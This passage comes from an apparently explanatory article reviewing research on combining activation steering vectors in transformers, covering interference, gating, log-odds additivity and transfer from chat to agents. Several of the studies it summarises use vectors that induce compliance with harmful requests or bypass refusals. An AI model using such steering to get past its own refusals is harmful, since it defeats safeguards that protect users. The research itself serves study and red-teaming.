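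Whether several steering vectors can be added to a transformer without interfering with each other depends partly on how the transformer uses them.

### An exact sum with non-additive effects

A transformer splits text into pieces called tokens. For each token, the residual stream is a long list of numbers, h. Each layer computes an update from h and adds it:

h′ = h + F(h)

If a researcher adds a vector v before this layer, the layer outputs h + v + F(h + v). The vector remains a separate term in the running total unless a later layer cancels it. In the maze network, by contrast, no edit can reach the output through addition alone.

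Shih and colleagues tested whether this persistence matters. In two language models, they added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. Subtracting it early eliminated its effect on the task. The later layers therefore depended on the vector itself, not on another lasting signal quickly produced from it.

But persistence doesn't make the effects of two vectors additive. With both v and w in the stream, the layer computes F(h + v + w), and F is not linear. Transformers also rescale the stream before each layer uses it. Suppose the stream has length 3, v and w each have length 4, and all three are perpendicular. Adding v alone gives a total length of 5, so rescaling to length 1 reduces v to 4/5 = 0.8. Adding both gives a total length of √41, or about 6.4, so rescaling reduces v to about 0.62. Each vector therefore weakens the other, even though they are perpendicular.

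The effects of overlapping vectors can also add exactly. Suppose w points partly along v, so that adding w also slightly strengthens v's behaviour. If the response is linear, w has this side effect whether or not v is present, and the interaction term is zero. Whether two vectors are perpendicular therefore doesn't determine whether they interact.

### Two or more behaviours at once

Early attempts at combining vectors gave mixed results. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) reports that one 2024 study summed several vectors into one with little success, while a later study combined two by adding them at different layers. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues suspected that the failures came from badly chosen layers and strengths. To test this, they used vectors for three attributes (output language, compliance with harmful requests,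 and brevity) in four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and added each vector at the layer where it worked best alone.

Their score is the harmonic mean of each attribute's success rate and the answer's relevance, so one low value pulls the score down. Combining the vectors for language and compliance scored higher than written instructions in all four models, while combining those for language and brevity generally scored lower. The language and compliance vectors were almost perpendicular, but the language and brevity vectors overlapped slightly in late layers. Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors may need to be perpendicular to combine well.

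Three attributes are too few to establish that rule. The comparison with instructions is also uneven. Models often refuse a harmful request however the instruction is worded, so instructions are easy to beat whenever compliance is one of the targets.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, reached a more pessimistic result with 36 vectors for style traits such as formal tone or rhyme. They steered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Another language model rated each text from 0 to 100 for how strongly it expressed a trait and for how coherent it was. The table shows how far the average expression of two traits fell when the researchers applied both vectors instead of one.

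| How the two vectors were combined | Qwen: change in expression | Qwen: coherence | Llama: change in expression | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, after removing any overlap | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Each at a different layer | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Mean of the two tuned vectors | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Mean at equal length, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
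| Mean at equal length, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Some of this drop is not interference, because taking the mean of two tuned vectors halves each of them, so expression should fall even if their effects add perfectly. The first two rows are better evidence of interference, because those methods don't halve the vectors and expression still fell by 16 to 29 points. The texts also became much less coherent, so the two edits together may have been too large for the model to handle. One trait often dominated the other. With four vectors on realistic writing tasks, most methods produced no net expression of the requested traits.

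*GEMS* (2026) shows how easily one can mistake damage caused by where vectors are added for interference between them. It describes adding three directions at once while a model solves 50 school mathematics problems. The model solved 92 per cent when unedited, 98 per cent with constraints on the directions, sizes and location of the edits, and 4 per cent with plain addition and no constraints. But it also solved only 4 per cent when the researchers kept every other constraint and moved the edits from the output of the attention step to the output of the whole layer, so the change of location was enough to cause the collapse. Dropping only the requirement that the directions be perpendicular left accuracy intact, but one direction dominated the others in the text.

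### Letting the strengths vary

*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far. It tests 126 pairs in each of nine models, combining nine languages with fourteen behavioural directions. Simply adding the vectors at constant strengths scored 49.6 out of 100, compared with 72.4 for written instructions.

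The researchers then replaced each constant with a gate, a small formula that sets a vector's strength from the current stream. Gates trained separately and then combined scored 64.8, while gates trained together, with both edits active, scored 82.5. The directions were the same throughout, so plain addition failed largely because of the strengths. But unlike plain addition, the joint gates also had the advantage of training on examples that showed both attributes.

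These gated edits resemble the additive formula for the mouse, except that the strength of one edit can depend on the other, because each gate takes in a stream that the other vector has already changed at earlier layers. The edits at each layer still sum exactly, but they are no longer independent. After joint training, the two gates were more often strongly active at the same time and more often had opposite signs.

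Gurgurov and colleagues also report an "interference ratio", the length of the combined edit divided by the sum of the lengths of the two separate edits. It averaged 0.74 for plain addition and 0.79 for joint gates in one Llama model, where 1 would mean no cancellation. The ratio is a poor measure of interference in behaviour. Two perpendicular edits have a ratio of 0.71 if they are equally long and 0.79 if one is three times as long as the other, even though neither cancels any of the other.

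In their tests of general knowledge, two Llama models answered 70.7 per cent of questions correctly without edits, 62.3 per cent with one constant-strength vector and 41.6 per cent with two. One vector therefore lowered accuracy by 8.4 points on average. If the losses added, two would lower it by about 17 points, but they lowered it by 29. The comparison is rough, since the averages mix different attributes and accuracy is not a log-odds scale, but it suggests that two vectors together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

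Another response to interference is to stop using fixed vectors. In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a small non-linear network to recognise several attributes from a language model's activations, then moved the activations in the direction that raised the network's scores for the wanted attributes. This matched or beat averaging the vectors in tests on three models with up to three attributes. But in the tests by Gurgurov and colleagues, the same method scored 43.2, less than plain addition, so non-linearity alone is not a reliable solution.

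### A test on the log-odds scale

None of these studies of combined vectors measures the interaction term. The closest approach to a log-odds test combines one vector with a change to the prompt. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model yes-or-no questions about its personality. They pushed it towards a persona, such as a narcissist, by adding a vector at strength m and by putting N example answers in the prompt. Their model of the result is

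log-odds of the persona's answer = a · m + b + c · Nᵏ

where a, b, c and k are constants fitted to the data, and k is below 1 because each further example counts for less. The formula has no term in which m and N multiply, so it assumes that the vector and the examples contribute independently. Suppose a = 2, b = −4, c = 1 and k = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 16 examples before the persona's answer becomes as likely as the alternative. With m = 1 it needs only 4.

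For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. This is good evidence that the two kinds of influence approximately add. The test is imprecise, though, because with many examples the probability is close to 1 at every strength, and there even a large error in log-odds barely changes the probability. The pattern also broke down at large strengths, much as the top-right vector did in the maze.

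### From chat to agents

Researchers usually tune a vector's strength on single chat questions, but companies increasingly deploy language models as agents that reason in steps and call tools. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compares the two settings using vectors that induce or bypass refusals. In all five cases Pinto could check, the ratio of the effect in the agent to the effect in chat was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. Pinto therefore rejects the interpretation in an earlier analysis, also by Pinto, that the ratio is a property of the model, with some models amplifying steering and others weakening it.

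Pinto instead measured the whole curve of response against strength and found its midpoint, the strength that gives half the full effect.

| Model and edit | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint in agent | Agent as share of chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce | 4.84 | 5.85 | 121% |
| OLMo-2-7B, bypass | 17.9 | 12.4 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bypass | 17.0 | 6.2 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% |
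| Gemma-3-12B, induce | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% |

The vectors still worked in agents, but usually at a lower strength than in chat. Llama is the only model that clearly needed more, and a stricter rule for choosing the data makes even that uncertain. (Pinto excluded two other cases because their midpoints lay beyond the range where the measurements were trustworthy.)

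The midpoint can shift even when the effects of the context and the vector add. Suppose the log-odds of refusing are d − 5 in chat and d − 6 in the agent, where d is the vector's strength. The midpoint moves from 5 to 6, but each unit of strength adds 1 to the log-odds in both settings. If the effects add in this way, the whole curve should shift sideways without changing shape. Such a shift accounted for most of the difference between the settings, but in three of five cases the curve shifted by different amounts at low and high response levels, so the effects were not exactly additive in those cases.

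The sliding might happen because the agent's prompt already moves the activations some way along the vector. Pinto found that this starting position did differ between settings. In Llama, however, the agent needed more steering, although the difference in starting position implied it would need less.

Pinto steered with one vector at a time, but the two Qwen2.5-7B rows suggest that combining vectors could be a problem. In the agent, the midpoint fell to 36 per cent of its chat value for one edit and to 63 per cent for the other. If two combined vectors shifted this unequally, a balance that a researcher tuned in chat would be wrong in the agent.

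### Relevance to the maze network

Single steering vectors have worked in many language models, which makes it less likely that the cheese vector was a quirk of one small network. The evidence on combining vectors is harder to apply to the maze policy, because the mouse can't go to the cheese and the corner at once, and both edits change the odds of that single choice. A language model can answer briefly and in German at the same time, so a researcher can score each attribute separately. A closer parallel would be an experiment that measures the interaction term for two vectors that affect a language model's answer to the same yes-or-no question.

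The likely causes of interference differ too. Researchers usually add language-model vectors to the residual stream, the list of numbers the model keeps for each token, at every token. Rescaling there can make the vectors weaken each other. The maze network has no such rescaling, and its two vectors may act mainly on different parts of the maze image. Failures to combine vectors in language models are therefore weak evidence that the maze edits interfere. A success that depends on the vectors being perpendicular in the residual stream would also not explain why the maze edits combine.
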